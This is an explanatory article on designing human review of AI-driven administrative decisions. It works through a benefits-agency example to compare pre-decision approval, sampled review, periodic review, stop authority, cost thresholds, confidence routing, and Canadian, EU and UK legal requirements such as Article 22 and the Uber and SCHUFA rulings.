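# Human review checkpoints for AI decisions: approval in advance, sampled review, periodic review and the authority to stop

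## What a review checkpoint does, and the three kinds of review

A human review checkpoint is a defined point at which a person examines an AI system's decisions and can change what happens next. Organisations set up checkpoints where software makes or recommends important decisions, such as who gets a welfare benefit, whose loan application succeeds or what a medical scan shows. Checkpoints are part of what regulators and researchers call human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, by monitoring the system and intervening where necessary.

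A review is a checkpoint only if the reviewer can change what happens next. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and it had set up an external advisory group. The group could not alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The group was therefore not a checkpoint, however careful its members were.

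### One application, and where a person could step in

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system that makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Careful review takes 10 minutes and costs $8 per case, and it catches 60% of the errors in the cases reviewed. These numbers are illustrative.

A warehouse worker applies for housing support after her employer cuts her hours. She uploads three payslips. The system reads them, compares her income with tax records, applies the eligibility rules and refuses the claim, and a letter goes out that night. The refusal is a mistake, because the system counted a one-off payment for unused holiday on one payslip as regular monthly income.

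A person can first step in before the system reaches a decision. The EDPS gives a nearly identical example, in which a welfare eligibility system should recognise that someone's income records conflict with the income she declared, alert a human operator and, where necessary, hand over the case. Failing that, an official could read the file after the system has decided to refuse her claim but before the letter is sent. If the letter has already gone out, someone could review her case a week later in a sample of finished decisions. Even if nobody ever opens her file, an analyst could notice some months later that refusals have risen among people whose hours recently changed, and ask why.

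She can also appeal, but only if she realises the decision is wrong and has the time to contest it, whereas a checkpoint is the agency's responsibility.

### The three kinds of review

*Pre-decision approval* means that the agency holds a decision until a person has reviewed the case and agreed. Of the three kinds, this is the one designed to prevent harm to the applicant entirely, since the warehouse worker never receives the wrong letter. But it can only prevent errors that a reviewer can see in a single file. If the system refuses part-time workers slightly too often, each refusal may look defensible by itself.

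Reviewing all 10,000 decisions in the illustrative agency takes about 1,667 hours and $80,000 a month, or roughly twelve full-time reviewers. They catch 120 of the 200 errors. Applicants also wait longer, including the 9,800 whose decisions were already correct. If the agency hires enough reviewers for only 9,000 cases a month, the queue grows by 1,000 each month, and after six months a new applicant waits about three weeks just for the review. *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists such bottlenecks among the method's limitations, along with reviewers becoming less attentive as they tire.

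In *sampled review*, a person reviews a selected share of cases, usually after the decisions have taken effect. A spot check is an informal, unscheduled form of it. Services Australia, the Australian government's service agency, uses sampled review in its *Child Support Strategic Performance Measure 3 (SPM3) quality checking*. Each week it draws 50 completed applications from all the child support assessments that staff finalised the week before.

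In the illustrative agency, reviewing a random sample of 500 cases takes about 83 hours and costs $4,000 a month. The sample should contain around 10 errors, of which reviewers find 6. Each error found therefore costs $667, the same as when reviewers check every case. Sampling costs less in total but finds proportionally fewer errors. Its main benefit is that it gives the agency some information about the 9,500 cases nobody reviewed.

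With after-the-fact review, the agency discovers the warehouse worker's refusal too late to prevent it. It can pay her the arrears, but she may have missed her rent by then. The review protects other people from the same error only if the agency finds and fixes the cause. The EDPS adds that sampling can be unfair, because people outside the sample may live with errors nobody looked for, which is worst when the system performs badly for one particular group.

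*Periodic review* is a scheduled examination of the system's overall results and the reviewers' performance, rather than single cases. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from a systemic layer that works on aggregate data over days or weeks. The data include error rates by group, appeal outcomes and records of what reviewers changed. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO) expects organisations to log the AI decisions that people override and to reassess regularly where human review is most useful.

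Periodic review can reveal problems that more case-by-case checking would not. At the Australian benefits agency Centrelink, checkers reviewed a share of staff's work before payment, and a second group rechecked some of the new claims that the first group had passed. People made these decisions, not an AI system, but the checking problem is the same. The Australian National Audit Office's *Quality On Line Control for Centrelink Payments* examined both layers of checking. In 2010–11, the first group passed 91.2% of the new claims it checked. When the second group rechecked about 800 passed claims in 2010, only 82.2% (±2.7 points) were correct. The first group's own statistics did not reveal the errors it had missed.

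| Kind of review | What it can prevent | What it can only discover afterwards | Time (illustrative agency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-decision approval | Harm in the case under review, if the reviewer notices the error | Little by itself: errors that the reviewer passed, and patterns across cases, need another kind of review | All 10,000 cases: about 1,667 hours a month, and every applicant waits |
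| Sampled review, after effect | Repeats of a fault, once the agency fixes the cause | Errors in the sampled cases, and a rough error rate for the rest | 500 cases: about 83 hours a month, and nobody waits |
| Periodic review | Further errors from a worsening system or from weak reviewing | Differences between groups, changes over time, what reviewers miss | Rechecking 100 reviewed cases: about 17 hours, plus the analysis |

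### Timing and coverage are separate choices

Timing and coverage are separate choices. Timing is whether a reviewer looks before or after a decision takes effect, and coverage is whether the reviewer looks at all cases or only some. The EDPS calls sampling "inherently retrospective", which fairly describes common practice, but a sample can also be reviewed before the decisions take effect.

Centrelink's first layer of checking, Quality On Line, sampled work before payment. In 2010–11, according to the ANAO, staff processed 30.6 million activities and the software selected about 10% of them. A checker released each selected activity for payment or returned it for correction, usually on the same day. The three million checks cost an estimated A$12.4 million, or about A$4 each. Centrelink also ran a separate random survey after payment to measure how accurate its payments were overall. In the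 United States, the contractor CGS processes claims for the public insurer Medicare. It reviews samples of 20 to 40 claims from a provider, either before or after payment, according to its *Top Provider Questions*.

The remaining combination, reviewing every case after the fact, is rarer but sometimes necessary. If the benefits agency learns in June that its system has been misreading holiday pay since March, it may have to reopen every refusal it issued in between.

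Coverage need not be uniform either. At Centrelink, the share of work checked ranged from 2% for proficient staff to 100% for learners. Services Australia's *Updating proficiency for QOL* still ties the checking rate to proficiency, and proficient staff must show a correctness rate of at least 95% at a review every 12 months. That review can rest on as little evidence as five checked activities. Someone who gets 20% of activities wrong would pass five checks in a row about a third of the time.

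An AI system has no mix of new and experienced staff, so the agency would have to vary review coverage by type of case. It could release most claims at once and hold for human review only those with conflicting income records, such as the warehouse worker's, and a small random share of the rest. The Alan Turing Institute describes similar triggers for review, such as low system confidence or a sensitive context.

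In practice, agencies combine the three kinds of review. Services Australia checks and corrects all of a new starter's work until the person is proficient. It also checks a random sample of the previous business day's work, and every 12 months it rechecks a sample of the work its checkers have already reviewed.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents often use different terms for these arrangements. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human *on the loop* watches the system as it runs and steps in when something looks wrong. A human *in command* oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether, when and how to use it.

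These definitions roughly follow the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, in which an expert group convened by the EU recommends all three approaches. Other authors use the terms differently. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces "human in the loop" to 1950s American naval research on control systems such as missile fire control. Engineers treated the human as a component and wanted it to behave as simply as possible. The paper also lists about ten distinct meanings that the phrase has had in print since.

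The confusion persists in recent work. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates "in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial. That is pre-decision approval, which would count as "in the loop" under the expert group's definitions. The paper's example of "in the loop", a researcher who confirms the system's choice of trial participants, involves much the same work. A supplier who promises "a human in the loop" has therefore not said whether the payment waits for the human, or how many payments do. A contract or procedure should state both the timing and the coverage of the review.

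### Override and halt

A reviewer who finds a fault can *override* the system, which means rejecting or changing its output in one case. The reviewer can also *halt* the system, or a defined part of it, which stops it from making further decisions.

An override is enough for the warehouse worker, because the official reads the payslip, sees the holiday payment and grants the claim. But it does not help the next applicant with the same kind of payslip. Suppose, again only for illustration, that this one fault causes 30 of the agency's 200 monthly errors. Even if reviewers must approve every case, they catch only 18 of these errors, and 12 wrong letters go out each month. Halting the part of the system that handles irregular income stops these errors at once, provided that someone can decide those claims by hand in the meantime. Engineers would call that arrangement a *safe state*, the condition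 in which a halted system does no further harm.

Gaube and colleagues give a parallel from radiology. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI reading overrides it for that patient, while the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. Dividing the two powers between different people is common and may well be sensible, but the reviewer who has corrected the same mistake five times in a morning is often the first to have grounds for a halt. She can order one only if she holds *stop authority*, the recognised power of a named person or role to halt the system without first asking permission.

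### Catch rate and automation bias

The 60% in the illustrative agency is a *catch rate*, the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct. It affects both how many people the check protects and how accurately a sample measures the error rate. If a sample of 500 cases contains 10 errors, reviewers will find 6 and report an error rate of 1.2% instead of 2%. The agency can correct for this only if it has measured the catch rate some other way.

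Reviewers miss errors for several reasons. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the relevant information has to be available and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If the agency's review screen shows the income total but not the payslips, even an attentive reviewer can't check the total against them.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Here, the reviewer can read the words "holiday pay" on the payslip on the screen but still confirms the refusal, because the system has already produced a figure and agreeing with it feels safe. Adding reviewers does not fix this if they all start from the same figure.

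Signal detection also covers false alarms, which here are correct decisions that a reviewer mistakenly changes. The illustrative numbers leave these out, but a catch rate means little without the rate of mistaken overrides. If the agency's reviewers changed 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they would create 98 new errors while fixing 120, and the agency would be spending $80,000 a month for a net gain of 22 correct decisions.

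## Deciding how much review each decision needs

Few organisations can afford to have a person read the file before every decision takes effect, and many decisions do not need it. Some of the errors that the illustrative agency would catch by spending $80,000 a month would have led to nothing worse for the applicant than a second letter. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, advises organisations to match oversight to risk, with formal, fail-safe processes where people's rights are at high risk and lighter ones elsewhere. The EU's AI Act applies the same principle to high-risk systems.

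An agency lists the decisions its system makes, grades each one, and assigns it a type of review.

### Listing and grading the decisions

The list should contain decisions rather than systems, because one system usually makes several. The software that refused the warehouse worker's claim might also request missing documents from applicants, set the amount of each payment and suspend payments when someone's circumstances change. A mistaken suspension takes away money a family is already living on, which does more harm than the few days wasted by a mistaken request for a document.

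Each decision then needs four grades. Severity is the damage that one wrong decision does to the person concerned. The ICO points out that when an organisation processes data at scale, similar decisions may affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. A $60 cut that is a nuisance to one claimant can make another miss a rent payment. If the agency cannot reliably tell these claimants apart, it should grade severity by the effect on the second.

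Reversibility is how much of the damage a later correction repairs. Back pay replaces missing income but does not undo an eviction. Agencies tend to overrate reversibility because almost any decision can be reversed on paper, but the damage is repaired only if somebody notices the error and reverses the decision.

The number of people affected matters most when one fault repeats across many cases. Estimates of the likelihood of error should use the record for each type of decision, because the average for the whole system can hide a type with frequent errors. When a type of decision is too new to have a record, the cautious course is to assume a high error rate.

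A good grade on either severity or reversibility should not excuse a bad grade on the other. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* covers AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. It recommends a human confirmation step whenever such a system sends, approves, spends or changes a record, unless the action is both demonstrably low in expected impact and trivially reversible.

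For the benefits agency, the result might look like this (all grades are illustrative):

| Decision | Severity | Reversibility | People affected by one fault | Likelihood of error | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing document | Low | Full | Many | Low | Sampled review |
| Grant a claim | Low for the applicant, unless the agency later reclaims the money | Mostly | Few | Low | Sampled review |
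| Refuse housing support | High | Partial | Few, or many if a rule is at fault | Higher for irregular income | Pre-decision approval for doubtful cases, sampled review for the rest |
| Suspend a payment already in progress | Very high | Poor | Few | Not yet known | Pre-decision approval for every case |
| Change how the system counts income | High in total | Partial | Everyone | Not yet known | Approval of the change itself, then periodic review of its effects |

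### Canada's four impact levels

Canada requires its federal departments to do this kind of grading. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019, applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before such a system goes live, the department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The answers place the system at one of four levels, based on its likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on ecosystems, and on how long those effects last.

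| Level | Share of the maximum score | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | The department's deputy head |
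| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board |

The last two columns give the rules as they stood before the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes that amendment in general terms, as improving transparency, senior accountability and testing. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It also proposed that at Levels I and II people should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. Guidance from May 2026 confirms that human involvement still increases with the level, but a department should take the exact wording from the directive now in force.

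That guidance, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, also sets out the scoring. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from its risk score.

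This deduction can determine whether a human is needed. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers its total to about 81 points, or 48%, which puts it in Level II, where the system may decide alone. The department earns the deduction through consultation, data quality, privacy safeguards, audit trails and routes of appeal. These measures are worth having, but hardly any of them would stop the warehouse worker's letter from going out.

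Oddly, the weights also place a system with the highest possible marks for both impact and type of decision only at Level II, because those marks total 60 points, or 36% of the maximum. To reach Level III, it needs about 26 more points from the questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the data. A system that can do serious harm will probably pick up many of those points anyway. Still, an organisation that designs its own scheme should let irreversible harm trigger human review by itself, so that good scores for data can't offset it.

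Departments that do not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This lets them complete the form, but a department that knows less about its system can get a lower score as a result. Requiring them to select the option with the highest score would be safer.

The directive also applies one level to everything a system does. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage Employment Insurance work put the system at Level I, so the directive did not require direct human involvement in any of its cases. At Level III, it would have required a human decision in all of them. The directive does not provide for a person to decide the doubtful cases while the system decides the clear ones, although a department at Level I or II is free to add this arrangement.

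### When review beforehand is worth its cost

A simple calculation can settle many of the choices that impact levels leave open. Reviewing a case before the decision takes effect costs a certain amount, r. The review only helps if the system's decision is wrong, which has probability p, and if the reviewer notices, which happens with probability c, the catch rate. It then prevents a loss, L. On average the review is worth its cost when

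p × c × L > r.

In the illustrative agency, p is 2%, c is 0.6 and r is $8, so the threshold is $8 / (0.02 × 0.6), or about $667. This equals the agency's cost per error found, so the rule amounts to spending about $667 to catch an error only if the error would do more damage than that.

L is the loss that later correction cannot undo. If the agency would find and fully correct the mistake next week anyway, checking beforehand gains very little. L therefore depends on how well the agency corrects its mistakes later. Suppose the warehouse worker's refusal costs her $2,000 in support over five months and $300 in late fees and interest. If she is certain to get the $2,000 back, L is $300, and the case falls below the threshold. But if people in her position have only an even chance of ever getting a correction, L is $300 plus half of $2,000, or $1,300, and the agency should review her case before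 refusing her.

A wrongly refused applicant may have less than an even chance of getting the decision corrected. If reviewers check a random sample of 500 cases out of 10,000 and catch 60% of errors, she has a 5% chance of being selected and a 3% chance of a correction through review. Otherwise she has to appeal, and many people don't. Before an agency calls its refusals reversible because applicants can appeal, it should check how many wrongly refused applicants do.

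L should include the loss to anyone, above all to the applicant. A wrongful refusal saves the agency money, so if the agency counts only its own costs, L for refusals comes out near zero and reviewing them never seems worthwhile, while mistaken grants look expensive.

Nobody can estimate L to the dollar, but a rough guess is usually enough. Only decisions near the $667 threshold need a careful estimate. An unnecessary request for a document does perhaps $20 of damage, and a wrongful suspension that ends in eviction may do $20,000, both far from the threshold. Decisions well above the threshold get pre-decision approval, those well below it get sampled review, and both groups get periodic review.

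The agency should also add the cost of waiting to r. If the delay costs each applicant $5 on average, r rises to $13 and the threshold rises to about $1,083. The warehouse worker's $1,300 still narrowly justifies a review.

### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

The 2% error rate is an average, and some cases are much riskier than others. Many AI systems produce a confidence score with each output, so an agency can hold low-scoring cases for a reviewer and release the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction.

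Suppose the least confident 10% of the illustrative agency's cases contain 60% of its errors. Those 1,000 cases include 120 errors, a rate of 12%. The threshold for reviewing them drops to $8 ÷ (0.12 × 0.6), or about $111. The other 9,000 cases include 80 errors, a rate of about 0.9%, and their threshold rises to $1,500.

| Illustrative agency | Cases | Errors | Cost of review | Errors caught | Threshold for L |
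|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 200 | $80,000 | 120 | $667 |
| Least confident 10% | 1,000 | 120 | $8,000 | 72 | $111 |
| The rest | 9,000 | 80 | $72,000 | 48 | $1,500 |

By reviewing only the doubtful cases, the agency catches 72 errors instead of 120 with a tenth of the budget. If each error does $1,300 of lasting damage, this prevents $93,600 of loss for $8,000. Reviewing the rest would cost $72,000 and prevent $62,400 of loss, so it isn't worthwhile under the rule.

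The agency can also use the rule to calculate the error probability at which a case should go to a person, which is r ÷ (c × L). For a loss of $1,300 it is about 1%, and for a loss of $20,000 it is less than 0.1%. The cut-off should therefore differ between types of decision. A single confidence threshold for the whole system is easier to configure, but it sends too many low-stakes cases to review and lets too many high-stakes ones through.

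Counting mistaken overrides strengthens the case for routing. At the illustrative rate of 1%, reviewers of the 9,000 confident cases would fix 48 errors and create about 89 new ones. If a mistaken change does as much harm as an existing error in the same group, no value of L makes that review worthwhile. In the 1,000 doubtful cases, the same reviewers would fix 72 errors and create about 9. Across all 10,000 cases, counting mistaken overrides raises the threshold from $667 to roughly $3,600, so the warehouse worker's $1,300 no longer justifies reviewing every case.

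### When the confidence score is wrong

This assumes that the score picks out the errors. A score is well calibrated if about 95% of the cases given 95% confidence are correct. If the agency's scores were unrelated to errors, the 1,000 held cases would contain only 20 errors, their proportional share. Reviewers would catch 12 of them, at a cost of $667 per error. Another 180 errors would go out among the released cases, where the agency expects 80.

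In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how a rule of this kind behaves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke used eight versions of the setup, with small differences in the instructions or answer format, and compared the model's labels with those of human coders. All eight versions performed about equally well, agreeing with the coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions. Yorke then applied the same hypothetical review rule to each version, flagging every answer with a score below 0.99.

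In the default version, the rule worked reasonably well. It flagged 36% of the answers, and the model's accuracy on the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. These figures imply that the flagged answers contained about 65% of the disagreements with the human coders. In another version, where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the same rule flagged 0.9% of the answers, which contained less than 2% of the disagreements, because nearly every score was close to one whether the label was right or not. Across the eight versions, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

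In the illustrative agency, that range would mean 90 to 4,100 reviews a month, or 15 to 683 hours of work. Somebody who edits the system's instructions could unknowingly empty or overload the review queue.

The study covers one task and one older model, and nobody reviewed the flagged answers. When the model reasons first, the extraction procedure may take its score from a point before the final answer, so the score may not measure confidence in that answer. The study is therefore weak evidence about how confident such models are. It is still almost as useful as a warning about routing, because an agency that buys a system may not know what its supplier's confidence score measures either. The warehouse worker's payslips, for example, were perfectly legible. If the score reflects how clearly the system could read the figures, her case gets a high score and the mistake about the holiday payment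 never reaches a reviewer.

An organisation could also run the system several times and review the cases where the answers differ, which would catch some errors. In Yorke's experiment, the eight versions disagreed on 24.3% of questions. But on 191 others, all eight gave the same label and the human coders had chosen a different one. These were just over half of the default version's disagreements with the coders. Some of the 191 may be the coders' mistakes or questions that fit two topics. Even so, eight versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

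The agency can test its routing by having people review a random sample of the released cases, including those with the highest scores, and comparing the number of errors they find with the number expected from the scores. It needs to repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the mix of applicants changes.

### What the calculation leaves out

The rule p × c × L > r adds up losses without accounting for who bears them. A $1,300 loss counts the same for a family without savings as for anyone else, and 200 errors count the same whether they are spread evenly over all applicants or concentrated in one group.

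Confidence routing can make such a concentration worse. Misread holiday pay causes 30 of the agency's 200 illustrative errors. If the system is confident about these cases, all 30 fall among the released 9,000, and most of the people affected will be workers with irregular hours. The average error rate in the released group still looks excellent at 0.9%. A sensible agency would therefore send some cases to a reviewer whatever their confidence score, such as every refusal involving irregular income, and compare error rates between groups.

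People sometimes have a claim to a human decision regardless of the costs. A person accused of fraud may reasonably expect somebody to consider her explanation even if the system is right 99.9% of the time, and in some cases the law gives her that right. Canada's directive similarly requires a human to make the final decision at its upper levels, III and IV, even if the system rarely errs. An organisation can first decide which decisions always need a person, then use the cost calculation for the others.

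Each approach is also a check on the other. A rule that a human must decide can be met even if that human reviews poorly. If reviewers at a mandatory checkpoint catch 5% of errors, each error caught costs the illustrative agency $8,000, and the agency would do more good by spending the money on raising the catch rate.

### Splitting decisions, and adding them up

Grading also goes wrong when an organisation grades each step of a decision separately. Suppose the system reaches a refusal in four steps: it reads the payslips, classifies each payment, compares the total with tax records and applies the eligibility rules. If each step introduces an error in 0.5% of cases, the threshold for reviewing a step is about $2,667, and a lasting loss of $1,300 is too small for any of them to qualify. The refusal as a whole has a combined error rate of 2%, which lowers the threshold to $667, so it does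 qualify for review. This happens, without anyone intending it, whenever different teams own different steps and each team assesses its own.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* closes much of this gap. A system falls under the directive if it makes one of a series of decisions that contribute to the final one, or if it gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation, even though the officer decides. Sorting applications by complexity counts too, if the machine defines the criteria. The guide excludes automated calculations and plain legal criteria such as a minimum age, but this exclusion can be hard to apply. In the warehouse worker's case, adding up her payslips is a calculation, but treating a one-off holiday payment as regular income is a judgement. A department could easily describe the software that did both as a calculator.

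Small decisions cause the reverse problem, because they can be harmless individually but harmful in total. Suppose 200 of an agency's 10,000 monthly cases contain an error that underpays someone by $50. Reviewing every case beforehand would cost $80,000 a month to save $6,000, so the rule correctly excludes it. The errors still take $10,000 a month from people on low incomes. Someone underpaid by $50 every month for two years loses $1,200, and the agency should have graded her case on that figure.

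The number of people affected doesn't change the rule's result when errors are independent, since reviewing ten times as many cases brings ten times the benefit at ten times the cost. The number does matter when one fault affects everybody, because a single review can then protect them all. Suppose the agency plans to change how the system counts income, and there is a 2% chance that the change would underpay all 10,000 claimants by $50 a month. A reviewer with a 60% chance of spotting the fault prevents an expected loss of $6,000 in the first month alone. That would justify paying a specialist for several days to examine the change before it takes effect, although no single $50 decision would justify ten minutes of review.

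The Government of Canada's timetable for reassessment takes some account of scale. Departments complete the impact assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The guidance suggests more frequent updates for systems with high volumes or many clients, and for those at Levels III and IV. A benefits agency has the same reason to reassess the impact level of a minor decision once a system starts making it ten thousand times a month.

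## Checking whether the law requires a person to review each case

An organisation can use the cost calculation to decide how much review a decision gets only where the law leaves it a choice. Many data protection laws treat a decision about a person as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The organisation then needs special permission to make the decision, must give the person extra safeguards, or both.

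For each type of decision on its list, the benefits agency therefore has to find out whether the law allows software to decide alone. If the agency relies on a reviewer instead, it also has to find out whether the reviewer's work would legally count as human involvement.

### The EU rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) traces this right to a French statute of 1978, by way of an earlier EU law that courts and regulators rarely applied. The paper's examples of a legal effect include a decision about a social benefit granted by law, so Article 22 would cover the refusal the warehouse worker received.

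Under the article's three exceptions, an organisation may leave a significant decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency will usually need an authorising law, because it has no contract with its applicants, and someone who needs help with the rent is hardly free to refuse consent.

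Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to reconsider it. A law that authorises solely automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, and 12 of them include a right to human intervention after the decision.

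Software can significantly affect a person before anyone makes a formal decision about them. SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court that examined it found that sending a risk report about someone had a significant effect on that person, though not a legal one. The court left open whether SyRI's reports met the full definition in Article 22, because it decided the case on the right to private life. Still, an agency whose software selects people for fraud investigation should list that selection as a separate decision.

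### When the score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union weakened many organisations' assumption that Article 22 does not concern them because an employee makes the final decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. It sells these scores to banks, which decide whether to grant loans.

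The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Michalsons quotes the ruling. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so it made no difference that bank staff took part. The court then sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

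The ruling does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, notes that the judges took their description of the banks' behaviour from the German court. The case concerned a score that one company supplied to another. The judges' reasoning seems to apply equally to a benefits official who receives a recommended refusal and nearly always confirms it, but they did not decide such a case.

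A high rate of agreement is weak evidence by itself, because reviewers should usually agree with an accurate system. The illustrative agency's system is right in 98% of cases, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 98% of them. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors and make no mistaken changes agree in 98.8% of cases, and reviewers who approve everything without reading it agree in 100%. A court could hardly tell these reviewers apart by their agreement rates, so the agency needs other evidence of what its reviewers do.

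### Why the court discounted Uber's reviewers

Uber lacked such evidence when four of its drivers took it to court. The company had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then took the final step. Uber's internal protocols told these employees to analyse other facts as well as the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. On paper, this was approval in advance by two people.

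The court nevertheless found that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, Uber said that staff in Kraków investigated every fraud signal by hand. But the court had no examples or figures showing that the team had spoken to a blocked driver and based its decision on the conversation. The lower court had accepted the reviews as human involvement. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a group of London barristers, one of whom advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the higher court's finding that they were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

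The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible. The ruling does not oblige organisations to interview everyone, but an interview leaves evidence that a person was involved and can also correct the decision. If an official had called the warehouse worker about her payslips, she could have explained the holiday payment in a minute.

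Uber's employees may have studied all four files closely, but the company lost on three of them because it could not show what the employees had done. A log showing only a name and a time would not have helped much. The benefits agency should record which documents the reviewer opened, what she considered and why she agreed or disagreed with the system.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions that it found were made without any human involvement. CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated on the case, lists these decisions in *Automated decisions* (2026) as temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that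 Uber will appeal, so the findings are not final.

The temporary deactivations are the most relevant to a benefits agency. The Dutch authority treated them as significant decisions because a blocked driver cannot earn money through the app. Similarly, a claimant whose payment is suspended during a check still has to pay rent, even if the agency regards the suspension as a precaution.

Hennis (2026) points out in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Article 22 binds the organisation that decides about the person, whoever built the system, so an agency that buys its software still has the duty. The supplier's documents can only describe the tool, so they cannot show that an official at the agency read the file.

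### Britain allows more automation, with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its rules on solely automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the new articles allow these decisions by default, whereas the old Article 22 prohibited them unless an exception applied. An organisation that makes such a decision must give the person information about it, let her make representations, provide human intervention and let her contest the outcome.

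Stricter rules apply if the decision rests even partly on special category data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin and religion. According to the ICO, such a decision is permitted if the person has given explicit consent. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law, and the organisation must also meet a condition of substantial public interest.

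One system can easily fall under both sets of rules. The warehouse worker's claim involves payslips and tax records, so a British agency could let the system refuse it if the safeguards are in place. If the next applicant attaches a letter about a disability and the system takes it into account, the decision rests partly on health data, and the agency needs either one of the permitted grounds or a person to review the case. The agency should therefore check what the system uses in each case as well as what the application form asks for.

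### What counts as meaningful involvement

The UK GDPR defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, but the articles leave "meaningful" open. The government can define it further in regulations. For now, the most detailed interpretation is the draft guidance that the ICO published on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, and organisations should check for a final version before they rely on the draft's wording. In the draft, the ICO expects the human to meet five criteria every time, and it does not present the list as complete:

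- She reviews the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome. In the warehouse worker's case, that means before the letter goes out.
- She is able to influence the outcome. An official who can only add a comment to a finished refusal is not.
- She has the discretion and authority to change the decision. If she needs a manager's permission for every change, the agency will struggle to show this.
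- She has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, such as its trouble with irregular payments.
- She takes into account the relevant data behind the decision. A reviewer who sees the income total but not the payslips cannot do so.

The ICO also says that designing the system does not count as human involvement, because it happens before any real decision. Entering data for the system to process, such as by scanning the payslips, does not count either. A manager who reviews the records from an automated clocking-in system and then decides to warn an employee about lateness does count.

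According to the draft, ad hoc spot-checking "isn't sufficient" because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. This doesn't make sampling unlawful, but an organisation cannot use a sample to claim that all its decisions involve a human. It owes the safeguards to everyone whose decision was solely automated.

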